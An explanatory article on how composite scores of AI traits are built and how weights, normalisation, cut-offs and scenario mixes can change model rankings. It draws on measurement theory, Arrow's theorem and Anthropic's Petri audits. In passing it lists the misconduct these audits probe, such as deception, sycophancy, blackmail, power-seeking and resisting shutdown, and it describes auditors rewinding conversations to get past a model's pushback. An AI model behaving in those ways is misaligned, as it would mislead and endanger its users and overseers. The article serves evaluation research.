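# Composite scoring of AI traits: how weights, sums and score thresholds can mislead

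## How several ratings become one score

A composite score of AI traits is a single number computed from several ratings of an AI system. A trait is a lasting tendency or capacity that people ascribe to the system, such as honesty. Evaluators can't observe honesty directly, so they infer it from behaviour, usually over many conversations. Each aspect that they rate separately and include in the composite is called a dimension. For example, a company might rate a chatbot on honesty, on refusal of harmful requests and on how far it avoids telling users what they want to hear, then publish the average of the three ratings.

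The technique is much older than chatbots. Statisticians have long used it to rank countries on competitiveness, innovation or sustainability, and a good deal of the practical advice on building such scores comes from that work. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which this intergovernmental organisation wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps, from defining the concept to drawing the charts. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* covers the same ground in plainer words. For a score of AI traits, most of the result hangs on five choices:

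1. which dimensions to include;
2. how to rate a system on each of them;
3. how to normalise the ratings, which means rescaling dimensions that come in different units so that one can combine them;
4. how to weight the dimensions and combine them into one result;
5. where to put a cut-off, a value of the score at which a classification or a decision changes.

### The running example

Suppose an evaluator rates three models from 1 to 10 on three dimensions, with higher always better. The models and the ratings are invented.

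| Model | Honesty | Resistance to flattery | Refusal of harmful requests | Composite, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.00 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7.33 |

Model A is honest and doesn't flatter, but it helps with many requests it should refuse. Model B is decent on all three traits. Model C is honest and refuses nearly all harmful requests, but it tends to flatter. With equal weights, each model's composite is the average of its row, so C scores a third of a point higher than A and B, which tie.

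Later sections reuse these nine ratings and change one scoring choice at a time. Each of the three models ranks first under at least one of these choices.

### Real scores, and why people want one number

Four kinds of real score appear alongside the invented one. Behavioural audits put a model through simulated conversations and rate its conduct. The main example is Petri, an open-source tool that the AI company Anthropic launched in October 2025. Capability indexes combine results from many tests of skill. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Scores for general intelligence measure how much of a human range of abilities a system covers. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that runs from 0% to 100%. Frameworks for AI consciousness use evidence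 about a system to estimate the probability that it has subjective experience, as attempted in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026).

Only the audits rate traits like those in the table above. The other three kinds are relevant because their builders face the same five choices.

The simplest reason to combine ratings into one score is to make models easier to compare. Petri now comes with 38 dimensions, and Anthropic's first published run covered 14 models. Rating that many models on every dimension would fill a table with 532 cells. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), uses a composite because ten separate scores are hard to compare across many agents. Anthropic also compared models by an overall "misaligned behavior" score when it reported Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the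 lowest-risk model of its first Petri run, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.

A single number also makes it easier to follow change. The OECD lists tracking progress over time among the advantages of composites for countries. Tracking AI models is harder because they improve until they get nearly everything right on a given benchmark, which then no longer separates them. Epoch AI built its index partly to compare models over longer periods than any single benchmark allows. Anthropic, where Petri originated, uses it in a similar way. It has made Petri part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and in September 2026 it reported Mythos 5.1 as "a slight regression" on overall misaligned behaviour.

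A single score also suits decisions, which tend to have two or three possible outcomes however many dimensions lie behind them. A customer picks one model, and a developer releases a model or holds it back. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index with the stated aim of helping users and decision-makers choose, and Shiller and colleagues hope that an estimate of the probability of consciousness can guide when to take precautions and which ones to take. The OECD adds that a single score attracts press coverage, and through it the attention of policymakers, which a long list of indicators seldom does.

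### Choosing and rating the dimensions

The OECD handbook's heading for the first step is "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured." The European Commission warns that defining the concept and picking the indicators may take up to two thirds of the time spent building a composite score.

One way to choose dimensions is to start from a theory. Hendrycks and colleagues took theirs from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on more than a century of test results. They used ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, working memory and visual processing. Most of the ten divide further, and general knowledge, for example, splits into commonsense, science, social science, history and culture.

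Petri's dimensions have a more practical origin in the behaviours that safety researchers want to catch. Anthropic's launch list included deception, sycophancy (flattery), encouragement of a user's delusions, cooperation with harmful requests, and attempts by a model to avoid being shut down. Users can take all the built-in dimensions, pick a few or write their own. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that a handful of the default dimensions rate the audit rather than the model, such as whether the scenario was believable or whether the conversation got stuck in a loop. A composite score for the model would have to leave those out.

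The dimensions a builder includes also determine what the score measures. The running example has a dimension for refusing harmful requests but none for answering harmless ones, so a model that refused every request could earn a 10 on that dimension. The safety index from Artificial Analysis measures both. It combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether a model still refuses when users try common tricks to get around its refusals.

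A rater scores the model on each dimension using a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. On an honesty rubric, a model might score 1 if it repeatedly makes claims it has good evidence against, and 10 if it never does, even when a false answer would please the user. The rater may be a person, but large evaluations often use an AI judge, a language model that rates another model's outputs against the rubric.

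In Petri, for example, a researcher writes a short instruction, called a seed, that describes a situation to test. *Inspect Petri*, the documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over the tool in 2026, gives the example of a seed about sycophancy toward a user in a manic episode. One model, the auditor, invents the user from the seed, writes the background instructions and talks with the model under test. If that model pushes back, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. The AI judge then reads the transcript and scores each dimension from 1 to 10, the same scale as in the running example, with a written justification that cites particular messages.

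One conversation is weak evidence of a lasting tendency, so evaluators run many and average the scores. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds against every model under test, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three AI judges from three companies then scored every transcript once, for 1,086 sets of scores per model. Each figure in a results table, such as a model's score for deceiving users, is therefore already an average of many judgements before anyone combines it with another dimension.

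The raters differ for other kinds of score. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, many adapted from human test batteries, and a person can check by hand whether a system solves them. Shiller and colleagues asked experts how likely a given system was to have each of a long list of properties, such as an internal model of itself. Where the answer was obvious, such as whether the system is carbon-based, the researchers filled it in themselves.

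### Putting the ratings on one scale

The running example needs no normalisation because all three dimensions run from 1 to 10 and point in the same direction, which is rare in real data.

Making all the ratings run in the same direction is the easy part of combining them. On most Petri dimensions a higher rating is worse, so a 10 for sycophancy means the model is very sycophantic, but on a few, such as "admirable", a higher rating is better. Before averaging them, a builder has to reverse one group, which on a 1-to-10 scale only requires subtracting each rating from 11. A sycophancy rating of 2 then becomes a 9 for resistance to flattery. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* does the equivalent for hallucination, a model's tendency to make up answers, by counting one minus the hallucination rate in its capability index.

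Units take slightly more work. Suppose that honesty came as a percentage of truthful answers while the other two dimensions stayed on the 1-to-10 scale. The commonly used min-max method rescales each dimension by its own lowest and highest values:

$$x' = 100 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

One method rescales each rating so that the lowest model in the group gets 0 and the highest gets 100, whatever the original unit. If the least truthful model scored 60% and the most truthful 90%, a model at 80% would get 100 × 20/30, or about 67. Another common method expresses each rating as a distance from the group's average, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread.

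The Epoch index takes a different route, because its 41 benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. It treats each model *m* as having a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark *b* as having a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and it estimates all of these together from the results. The expected score is

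$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope is how fast that score rises with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but a model needs about 35 extra points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The estimated capability is the composite score, so one calculation both normalises and combines the benchmark results. Epoch then fixes the units by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

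### Weighting, combining and drawing a line

The stated weight of a dimension is the multiplier that the designer attaches to it. The commonest arrangement is a weighted sum, in which the designer multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the products:

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$$

When the weights add up to 1, the composite score stays on the same scale as the ratings. With equal weights of one third each, Model C in the running example scores (8 + 5 + 9)/3, or 7.33.

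Hendrycks and colleagues also give equal weight, 10%, to each of their ten abilities, to reward breadth. GPT-5 scored 57 in total, with the full 10 points for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage. Its 2023 predecessor, GPT-4, scored 27. Version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's capability index has two layers of weights. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category count for 25% each, and the evaluations within a category have different weights. One coding evaluation counts for 15% of the whole index and the other for 10%.

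Designers can also ask other people for the weights. Shiller and colleagues work with 13 "stances", their word for theories of consciousness and looser views about when to attribute it. Each stance yields a probability that a system is conscious. They average these probabilities, giving more weight to stances that experts in a small pilot survey found more plausible.

The weighted sum is one combination rule, a formula that turns the dimension scores into one result. Another is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ratings together and takes a root (the cube root, for three dimensions). A third is the minimum, which is the lowest rating. The weighted sum is a compensatory rule because a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. This is why Model A, with a 3 for refusing harmful requests, gets the same score as Model B, which has no rating below 7. Under a minimum,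 Model A would score no higher than 3, whatever its other ratings were.

The last choice is the cut-off, which is needed to approve or reject a model but not to rank several. If the evaluator in the running example approves every model with a composite of at least 7, all three pass. If the cut-off is 7.2, only Model C does. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, the cut-off is the maximum score, 100%, which signifies artificial general intelligence.

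A cut-off can apply to a single dimension as well as to the total. *AgentAudit* computes a weighted sum of ten scores on a scale from 0 to 100, but caps the composite at 30 if an agent gets 29.9 or less for security, faithful tool use or execution integrity. With equal weights, an agent with 25 on security and 95 on the other nine scores would average 88, but the cap lowers its composite to 30.

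## Whether ratings of traits can be added

Model C comes first in the running example because its scores of 8, 5 and 9 add up to 22, while A and B each total 21. (With equal weights, totals and averages give the same order.) Adding the scores treats the step from 8 to 9 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and a point for honesty as equal to a point for refusing harmful requests. But rubrics usually describe what makes a 9 better than an 8 and seldom specify how much better it is.

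### Four kinds of scale

Scientists argued about whether such ratings can be added long before AI systems were rated. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured, for example how loud a tone seems to a listener. Its 19 members were still divided when they delivered their final report in 1940. One member argued that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until someone defined what it meant to add sensations.

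The committee's test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens helped to develop. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that people measure in several different senses. He sorted scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Changes that lose nothing | Example | Typical value one may report |
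|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-for-one swap | Football players' numbers | Most common value |
| Ordinal | Also which is greater | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median |
| Interval | Also whether two gaps are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Mean |
| Ratio | Also whether two ratios are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight | Mean |

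The last column is based on the principle that a conclusion shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that inches and centimetres, for example, are equally legitimate, so Stevens wanted people to use only statistics that lead to the same conclusion in either unit.

Rescaling ratings on an interval scale doesn't change which model has the highest total. If every rating *x* becomes *ax* + *b* (with *a* > 0), a model's total *T* over three dimensions becomes *aT* + 3*b*, so the totals stay in the same order. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order of the ratings, and some of these changes reorder the totals.

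Stevens counted scales of intelligence and of personality traits among his ordinal examples, though he allowed that intelligence tests try to approximate an interval scale. His later table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores (raw scores normalised by the group's average and standard deviation) as interval with a question mark. The question mark is fair because standardising only subtracts one constant and divides by another, so steps that were unequal stay unequal.

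### Same order, different winner

Suppose a second evaluator decides that a 5 on the rubric describes quite poor behaviour. She relabels 5 as 3 and 3 as 2, and leaves 7, 8 and 9 alone. No model received a 2 or a 4, but she can relabel those as 1.5 and 2.5 to keep the order.

| Model | Original ratings | Total | Relabelled ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 3 | 21 | 9, 9, 2 | 20 |
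| B | 7, 7, 7 | 21 | 7, 7, 7 | 21 |
| C | 8, 5, 9 | 22 | 8, 3, 9 | 20 |

Model B moves from joint last to first, although the ranking of the behaviours has not changed. A different relabelling puts A first. If 8 becomes 7.5, 7 becomes 6.5, 6 becomes 5, 5 becomes 4 and 4 becomes 3.5, the totals are 21 for A, 20.5 for C and 19.5 for B. Any of the three models can therefore come first without a change in the order of the ratings.

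Comparing A and C requires the extra information about how far apart the ratings are. Each model has a 9, and these cancel, leaving A's other 9 and its 3 against C's 8 and 5. C comes out ahead only if the step from 3 to 5 is bigger than the step from 8 to 9. On the original labels it is twice as big. On the second evaluator's labels the two steps are equal, so the models tie.

A sum needs a common unit across dimensions as well as equal intervals within each one. An evaluator could have even scales for honesty and for refusal and still not know whether one point of honesty is worth one point of refusal. The choice of unit affects the ranking, because changing the unit so that a dimension's scores double has the same effect as doubling that dimension's weight.

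### When adding does little harm

The usual objection is that people constantly add ordinal ratings and get useful results. Stevens agreed, granting the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" and saying that outlawing it would serve no good purpose. He warned that a mean misleads to the extent that the steps between ratings are unequal. Some statisticians go further and reject more of his scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complained that people still used his terms after almost fifty years without dealing with the classical criticisms or with newer methods of data analysis.

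I think the objection is right for many comparisons, and simple arithmetic can identify some of them.

One check is to sort each model's ratings from highest to lowest and compare them position by position. A model with 9, 8 and 5 beats a model with 8, 8 and 4 under every relabelling that applies to all dimensions alike, because its rating is at least as high in each position. None of the three pairs in the running example passes this check, which is why relabelling changed the winner so easily.

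Whether a lead is reliable also depends on its size. Suppose no label is more than *d* points away from where it would sit on a scale with equal steps. Each model's average is then off by at most *d*, so these errors can't reverse a lead of more than 2*d*. C leads A and B by a third of a point, so its lead is only guaranteed if every label is accurate to within a sixth of a point, and few rubrics can be relied on to be that accurate. A lead of two points would hold even with errors of almost a whole point.

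Adding is also harmless when the numbers come from counts. The share of conversations in which a model lied is one count divided by another, and Stevens put counting first among his ratio scales. One can average such shares, as long as readers take the result as a measure of how often the model lies and not of how serious the lies were.

### Combining ranks instead

An evaluator who distrusts the size of the steps can throw it away and keep only the order. The most popular way to do this for AI models is the mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. With *m* models and *n* dimensions, it is

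$$\text{win rate}_i = \frac{\text{number of times } i \text{ ranks above another model on a dimension}}{n(m-1)}$$

In the running example, each model is compared with the two others on three dimensions, making six comparisons. A wins four, C wins three and B wins two, so A comes first under any relabelling.

The drawback is that A's win rate would be the same if its 3 for refusing harmful requests were a 1 or a 6. Using win rates also doesn't entirely remove the assumption of equal steps. If there are no ties, ordering models by win rate is the same as ordering them by average rank, which treats the step from first to second as equal to the step from second to third. Stevens made the same point about rank-order correlation, which statisticians usually consider safe for ordinal data.

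Another weakness of win rates is that a model's position depends on which other models are in the table. For example, an evaluator might compare two models, P and Q, on five tests. P beats Q on the first three and loses on the other two, so P leads by three wins to two. The evaluator then adds a third model, R.

| Tests | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | P, Q | P, Q, R |
| 4 and 5 | Q, P | Q, R, P |

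P now has six wins out of ten, three against Q and three against R. Q has seven, two against P and five against R. Q has overtaken P although neither model's results have changed.

Adding two poor models, rated 6, 4, 6 and 5, 3, 5, also changes the leader in the running example. Both are worse than B and C on every dimension. C then wins nine of its twelve comparisons, while A and B win eight each, so C replaces A in first place.

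### Arrow's theorem

No cleverer way of combining the ranks would remove the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for elections around 1950, and Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restated his theorem with tests as the voters and models as the candidates. It says that no method of turning rankings on separate tests into one overall ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

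- **No dictator.** No single test decides the order of every pair of models regardless of the other tests.
- **Unanimity.** If one model ranks above another on every test, it ranks above it overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two models depends only on how those two rank against each other on each test.
- **Universality.** There are at least three tests and three models, and the method gives a ranking whatever the results are.

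The mean win rate meets the first two conditions and fails the third, as the example of P and Q showed. One way to try to restore independence is to compare models only in pairs and rank each pair by which model wins more tests, but the results can then form a cycle. In a nine-test example from Zhang and Hardt, the first model beats the second on six tests, the second beats the third on seven, and the third beats the first on five, so no overall ranking is consistent with all three results.

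Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use just the order of the ratings, so it does not apply to averages. An average also meets the independence condition, since C's 7.33 is the same whichever other models are in the table. But normalising the ratings first can break this condition. With min-max normalisation, the averages in the running example are 66.7 for A, 50 for C and 38.9 for B. Adding a very dishonest model with ratings of 1, 6 and 6 stretches the honesty scale, which shrinks the gap between B and C on honesty, and B overtakes C by 63.9 to 62.5.

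### How unstable real rankings are

The theorem shows that this can happen but not how often, so Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They measured each benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if all its tests rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Then they searched for the change that would disturb the overall ranking most without reordering the models on any single test.

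For the win-rate benchmarks, the researchers added weaker models. They first ranked the top fifth of the models by themselves, then added whichever of the others would change that ranking most. On more than half of the eleven benchmarks, at least one top model moved half as far as it possibly could. On the smaller benchmarks, that is a move of only a few places. With 26 models, the top fifth is about five, so half the possible distance is two places.

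For the benchmarks that average scores, the researchers replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones, which pulls all the models toward chance level on that test but keeps them in the same order. Among the top 100 models on the OpenLLM leaderboard, the worst combination of these changes reversed the order of 54% of all pairs and moved at least one model about 85 places. On SuperGLUE, whose tests are more alike, the worst combination reversed 12% of pairs.

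The correlation between diversity and the share of swapped pairs was 0.96 across the seven benchmarks and 0.61 for the win-rate benchmarks. Benchmarks whose tests disagree more therefore tend to have less stable rankings. This makes sense, because when all the tests agree, changing the method can't change the ranking.

These are worst cases, in which the search could scramble 99% or more of a test's answers. When at least half the answers on each test had to stay intact, OpenLLM's figure fell from 54% of pairs to 13%. It's also debatable whether scrambling answers is an irrelevant change. Scrambling 90% of a test's answers has the same effect on the ranking as cutting the test's weight to a tenth, and someone who chose the weights carefully would object to that. The experiment does show that a ranking on a diverse benchmark depends heavily on its weights.

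The research group built both measures into a software package, *BenchBench* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, 2024), which it uses to maintain a public comparison of benchmarks. More recent evidence suggests that diversity depends on how finely the tests are divided. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of benchmarks for AI agents, found that one underlying factor explained 67.1% of the variation in results between whole benchmarks, but only 32.0% between individual tasks. By Zhang and Hardt's reasoning, a capability index made of whole benchmarks should be fairly stable. The same reasoning gives no assurance that a trait score will be stable if its dimensions rank models differently, as they do for Model A, which is best on two and worst on the third.

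### Petri's ratings and its overall score

Petri's ratings look ordinal in Stevens's sense. The *Scorer* page in the documentation for the original version of Petri lists 36 default dimensions, some narrow, such as blackmail, and others broad, such as "disappointing". The sample rubric for power-seeking describes only a 1 (no power-seeking) and a 10 (active attempts to acquire power), so the judge has to decide what the eight scores in between mean.

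Anthropic ran its 2025 pilot on 111 scenarios and charted four of the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The overall score, "misaligned behavior", ran from about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 0.44 for the worst models. The three narrower scores were far lower:

| Score | Range or highest value in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Misaligned behavior | about 0.15 to 0.44 |
| Deception toward the user | about 0.07 |
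| Sycophancy | about 0.04 |
| Encouragement of user delusion | about 0.025 |

Even the best overall score was about twice the worst score for deception, so the overall score can't be an average of the three scores below it. It could still be calculated from other dimensions, but the evidence suggests it was judged directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 defines misaligned behavior as a "catch-all for many forms of concerning behavior" and lists it beside the narrower metrics without giving a formula. In Meridian Labs' code reference, Petri reports a mean and a standard error for each dimension but no composite.

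None of the 36 default dimensions is named "misaligned behavior". The closest match is "concerning", which covers anything concretely concerning or dangerous that the model does. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, which used Petri, describes that dimension as "holistic" and says it draws on the scores for the others, so its experimenters kept all the dimensions in the judge's instructions when they measured it. The judge therefore probably rates overall conduct directly, taking its other ratings into account.

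That would also explain the gap in the pilot. For example, a model might have ten conversations that each tempt it into a different kind of misconduct, and score 0.4 for that kind and 0 for the others each time. Each narrow score would then average 0.04 over the ten conversations, while a catch-all score would average 0.4.

A direct judgement avoids the problem of adding honesty to refusal. But the weights aren't written down, so a reader can't check how much deception the judge considers as bad as a given amount of help with a harmful request. A bad impression of one trait may also worsen the judge's view of the others.

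### Averages over conversations

Even a direct judgement of a trait involves addition, because Petri averages each dimension over many conversations. Suppose one model gets a 1 for concerning behaviour in nine conversations and a 10 in the tenth, while another gets a 2 in all ten. The averages are 1.9 and 2.0, so the second model looks slightly worse. If a 2 describes behaviour so trivial that 1.5 would be a better score, the second model's average drops to 1.5 and it looks better. Which model is worse depends on how serious one very bad conversation is compared with ten slightly bad ones, and an evaluator ought to answer that question openly. Looking at the worst conversations as well as the average would at least reveal the difference.

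Meridian Labs advises users to rely on differences between runs more than on absolute scores, and to rerun every side of a comparison if they change a rubric. In Stevens's terms, this treats the ratings as an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary. A judge that rates every model one point too severely doesn't change those differences, but switching judges partway through a comparison might, since Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) found systematic differences in severity among 16 models.

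On such a scale, ratios have no fixed meaning. The worst overall score in the pilot, 0.44, is 2.9 times the best, 0.15. If 0 and 1 stand for ratings of 1 and 10, the same two scores are 4.96 and 2.35, and the ratio is 2.1. Anthropic made a claim about a ratio when it reported that unfaithful thinking, where a model's reasoning gives a misleading picture of its output, had fallen "by more than half" between two Claude models. The claim is reasonable if a rating of 1 means no unfaithful thinking and the evaluator counts up from there, but readers need to know that the scale works this way.

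### The mix of scenarios

Anthropic warned with Petri 2.0 that scores are mainly meaningful in relative terms, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios could bring out a given behaviour, and that number is "largely arbitrary". If a set has twice as many scenarios that tempt the model to flatter, the average flattery score will roughly double, even though the model hasn't changed.

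The details of a scenario matter as much as the score. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic placed models in fictional companies where they found evidence of wrongdoing. GPT-5 scored about 0.25 for whistleblowing in the original version, but less than 0.05 when the instructions no longer gave it freedom to act on its own. When Anthropic later rewrote scenarios to make them more realistic, several models scored lower for taking unexpected initiative, probably because the opportunities had become harder to notice.

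Relative comparisons are safer, and some direct evidence supports them. In its audit of Opus 4.8, Anthropic used two different models as auditors to conduct conversations across about 1,300 scenarios. It found no case where switching auditors would have turned a significant advantage for one audited model into a significant advantage for another. But this check did not vary the scenarios.

For a narrow behaviour, changing the number of relevant scenarios tends to raise or lower all models' scores together, so the ranking stays the same. In an overall score, the mix of scenarios acts as a set of weights and can change the ranking. Suppose lower scores are better, and Model X averages 0.6 in scenarios about harmful requests and 0.1 in scenarios about flattery, while Model Y averages 0.2 and 0.4. If half the scenarios are of each type, X scores 0.35 and Y scores 0.30, so Y looks safer. If only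 a fifth are about harmful requests, X scores 0.20 and Y scores 0.36, so X looks safer. The ranking flips when harmful requests make up about 43% of the scenarios.

Petri's public set has grown from 111 scenarios in the pilot to 181 in version 2.0, and the comparison in the Opus 4.8 system card used 346. Overall scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, and even the order of two models could change from one version to another if the models fail in different ways.

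## What a total measures when its parts differ

In the running example, models A and B both total 21. A has two 9s and a 3, and B has three 7s. Suppose the evaluator has ensured that a point means the same at every level of every dimension, so the ratings can be added. It still isn't obvious what the two models are tied on. They might share a single quality that shows up differently in each, or they might have nothing in common except the sum.

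### Ratings as effects and ratings as parts

Psychologists distinguish two ways that ratings can relate to what a score is named after. In a reflective measure, one underlying trait causes the ratings. For example, extraversion makes a person tend to agree with both "I enjoy parties" and "I start conversations". In a formative measure, the ratings together make up the thing being measured. *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators* (Beauducel, Leue and Hilger, 2016) gives the example of software usability, which an international standard defines by effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. This definition doesn't require an underlying usability that makes a program efficient.

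A psychologist who drops the question about parties still has a measure of extraversion, though a shorter and noisier one, whereas dropping satisfaction from the standard would change what "usability" means. Reflective ratings should also correlate with each other because they share a cause, but the parts of a formative measure may or may not.

The usual equation for a reflective measure is the one-factor model:

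$$x_j = \nu_j + \lambda_j \eta + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the rating on dimension *j*, $\eta$ is the underlying trait, and $\nu_j$ is the rating to expect when the trait is at its average of zero. The loading $\lambda_j$ is the amount by which the rating rises for each unit of the trait, and $\varepsilon_j$ is everything else that affects the rating. A formative measure turns this around and computes the trait from the ratings:

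$$\eta = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \dots + \beta_px_p$$

Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares (2024), in *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective*, work through a case with three standardised ratings whose loadings are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The best estimate of the trait is then

$$0.14x_1 + 0.28x_2 + 0.57x_3$$

so the third rating counts about four times as much as the first. A plain sum counts them equally, which would be the best choice if all three had the same loading and the same amount of error. The cost of getting this wrong is modest here. The squared correlation with the trait is 0.51 for the plain sum and 0.58 for the best weights. But both figures depend on there being one trait to estimate.

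A builder can check whether a single trait underlies the ratings, because the one-factor model predicts how they should correlate. For standardised ratings, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would give correlations of 0.15, 0.21 and 0.35. If every loading is positive, every correlation must be too. In the running example, resistance to flattery and refusal of harmful requests correlate at −0.98 across the three models, and honesty and refusal at −0.65. These models are invented, so they aren't evidence about real ones, but a pattern like this in real data would rule out a single trait that raises all three ratings.

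### Alignment and trustworthiness

Alignment could be either kind of measure. On a reflective reading, it is a disposition inside the model, perhaps a settled concern for what its users and developers want, that produces honest answers and refusals. Training that strengthened this disposition would raise all the ratings together, and evaluators could make a fair guess about untested behaviour. On a formative reading, alignment is a name for a list of desirable behaviours. A model could then become more aligned by flattering users less, even if nothing else changed.

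Trustworthiness looks more like usability. An assistant that gives accurate answers but leaks confidences has one part of what people want and lacks another. We don't need a better theory of trustworthiness to explain this. Anthropic's catch-all score for misaligned behaviour also fits the formative reading.

People who quote an alignment score often seem to want the reflective reading, since only that reading supports predictions about new situations. But the reflective reading needs evidence that a total can't supply. To look for such evidence, a developer could train a model to flatter less and see whether its honesty and refusals also change, although a change could also be a side effect of the training. The formative reading doesn't need this evidence, but it makes every dimension and weight part of a definition that the builder has to defend.

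Beauducel and colleagues point out that even a researcher who starts from a reflective model ends up with a formative calculation, because any score one can compute is a weighted sum of the ratings. They therefore recommend testing how well the computed score reproduces the correlations between the ratings, even when the one-factor model fits.

### The dispute over sum scores

Statisticians who study psychological tests still disagree about whether a plain sum is good enough. McNeish and Wolf (2020) argued in *Thinking twice about sum scores* that adding up answers is less neutral than it appears. A sum gives the same ordering as a one-factor model with equal loadings and equal error variances, so they think a researcher who uses a sum should show that this strict model fits.

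Their main example uses six ability tests that 301 students took in the 1930s. They fitted a one-factor model with unequal loadings and picked out two students with the same total.

| Test | Loading | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph comprehension | 0.82 | 5 | 2 |
| Sentence completion | 0.85 | 6 | 3 |
| Word definitions | 0.79 | 4 | 1 |
| Speeded addition | 0.17 | 3 | 5 |
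| Speeded dot counting | 0.18 | 5 | 10 |
| Telling curved from straight letters | 0.26 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | | 28 | 28 |

The model put the first student 1.43 standard deviations above average and the second 0.88 below. The loadings show that this gap comes from a factor that is nearly all verbal skill. McNeish and Wolf found that the one-factor model fitted badly and that two factors, verbal skill and speed, fitted well. When they scored the two abilities separately, the sums agreed almost perfectly with the model's estimates, sharing 99% of their variation for verbal skill and 96% for speed. The example is therefore a strong argument against adding two abilities together but a weak one against equal weights. A reader could not tell from the total of 28 or the model's score of −0.88 that the second student is fast but poor with words.

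Widaman and Revelle defended the sum in a critique, McNeish answered it in 2023, and Widaman and Revelle replied. Their main objection is that a sum doesn't presuppose the strict model. If a single factor of any form accounts for the answers, adding them is reasonable, and unequal loadings affect only which formula to use for the sum's reliability. Sums also have a practical advantage, because their weights stay the same across studies, whereas estimated weights change with every sample.

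In *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) pointed out that under a wide range of models for yes-or-no questions, people with higher sums have more of the underlying trait on average. Under the simplest of these, the Rasch model, the sum contains all the information about the trait, so it makes no difference which questions a person got right. They also argued that a sum can be useful when the questions measure different things, because its value ultimately lies in predicting events that people care about.

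McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, accepted the mathematics but doubted that it covers ordinary practice. The guarantee about ordering holds for yes-or-no questions about a single trait and quickly fails when there are several traits. He cites a review of 1,409 published factor analyses, of which only 9.5% involved a single dimension. He also worried that researchers would take the article he was responding to as permission to keep adding up answers without checking anything, as most already do.

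In their rejoinder, Sijtsma and colleagues agreed that in many cases one should first show that a model fits, but noted that such models seldom fit well under serious testing. They also defended equal weights on grounds of fairness, since an examiner who weights questions by a statistical estimate can't easily tell candidates in advance which ones will count most, or explain why.

The two sides largely agree that the mathematical case for using a sum to measure one trait assumes that there is one trait. This is the most relevant point for composites of AI traits, because honesty, resistance to flattery and refusal appear to be different traits. Researchers can add them without showing that they share a common factor, but the total is then a formative score or a tool for prediction, and the theorems about ordering don't support it.

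### Same diagnosis, different symptoms

The same symptom total can cover very different cases of depression. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including sad mood or loss of interest, so two patients can each have five symptoms and share only one. Some symptoms also have opposite forms, such as sleeping and eating much less than usual or much more.

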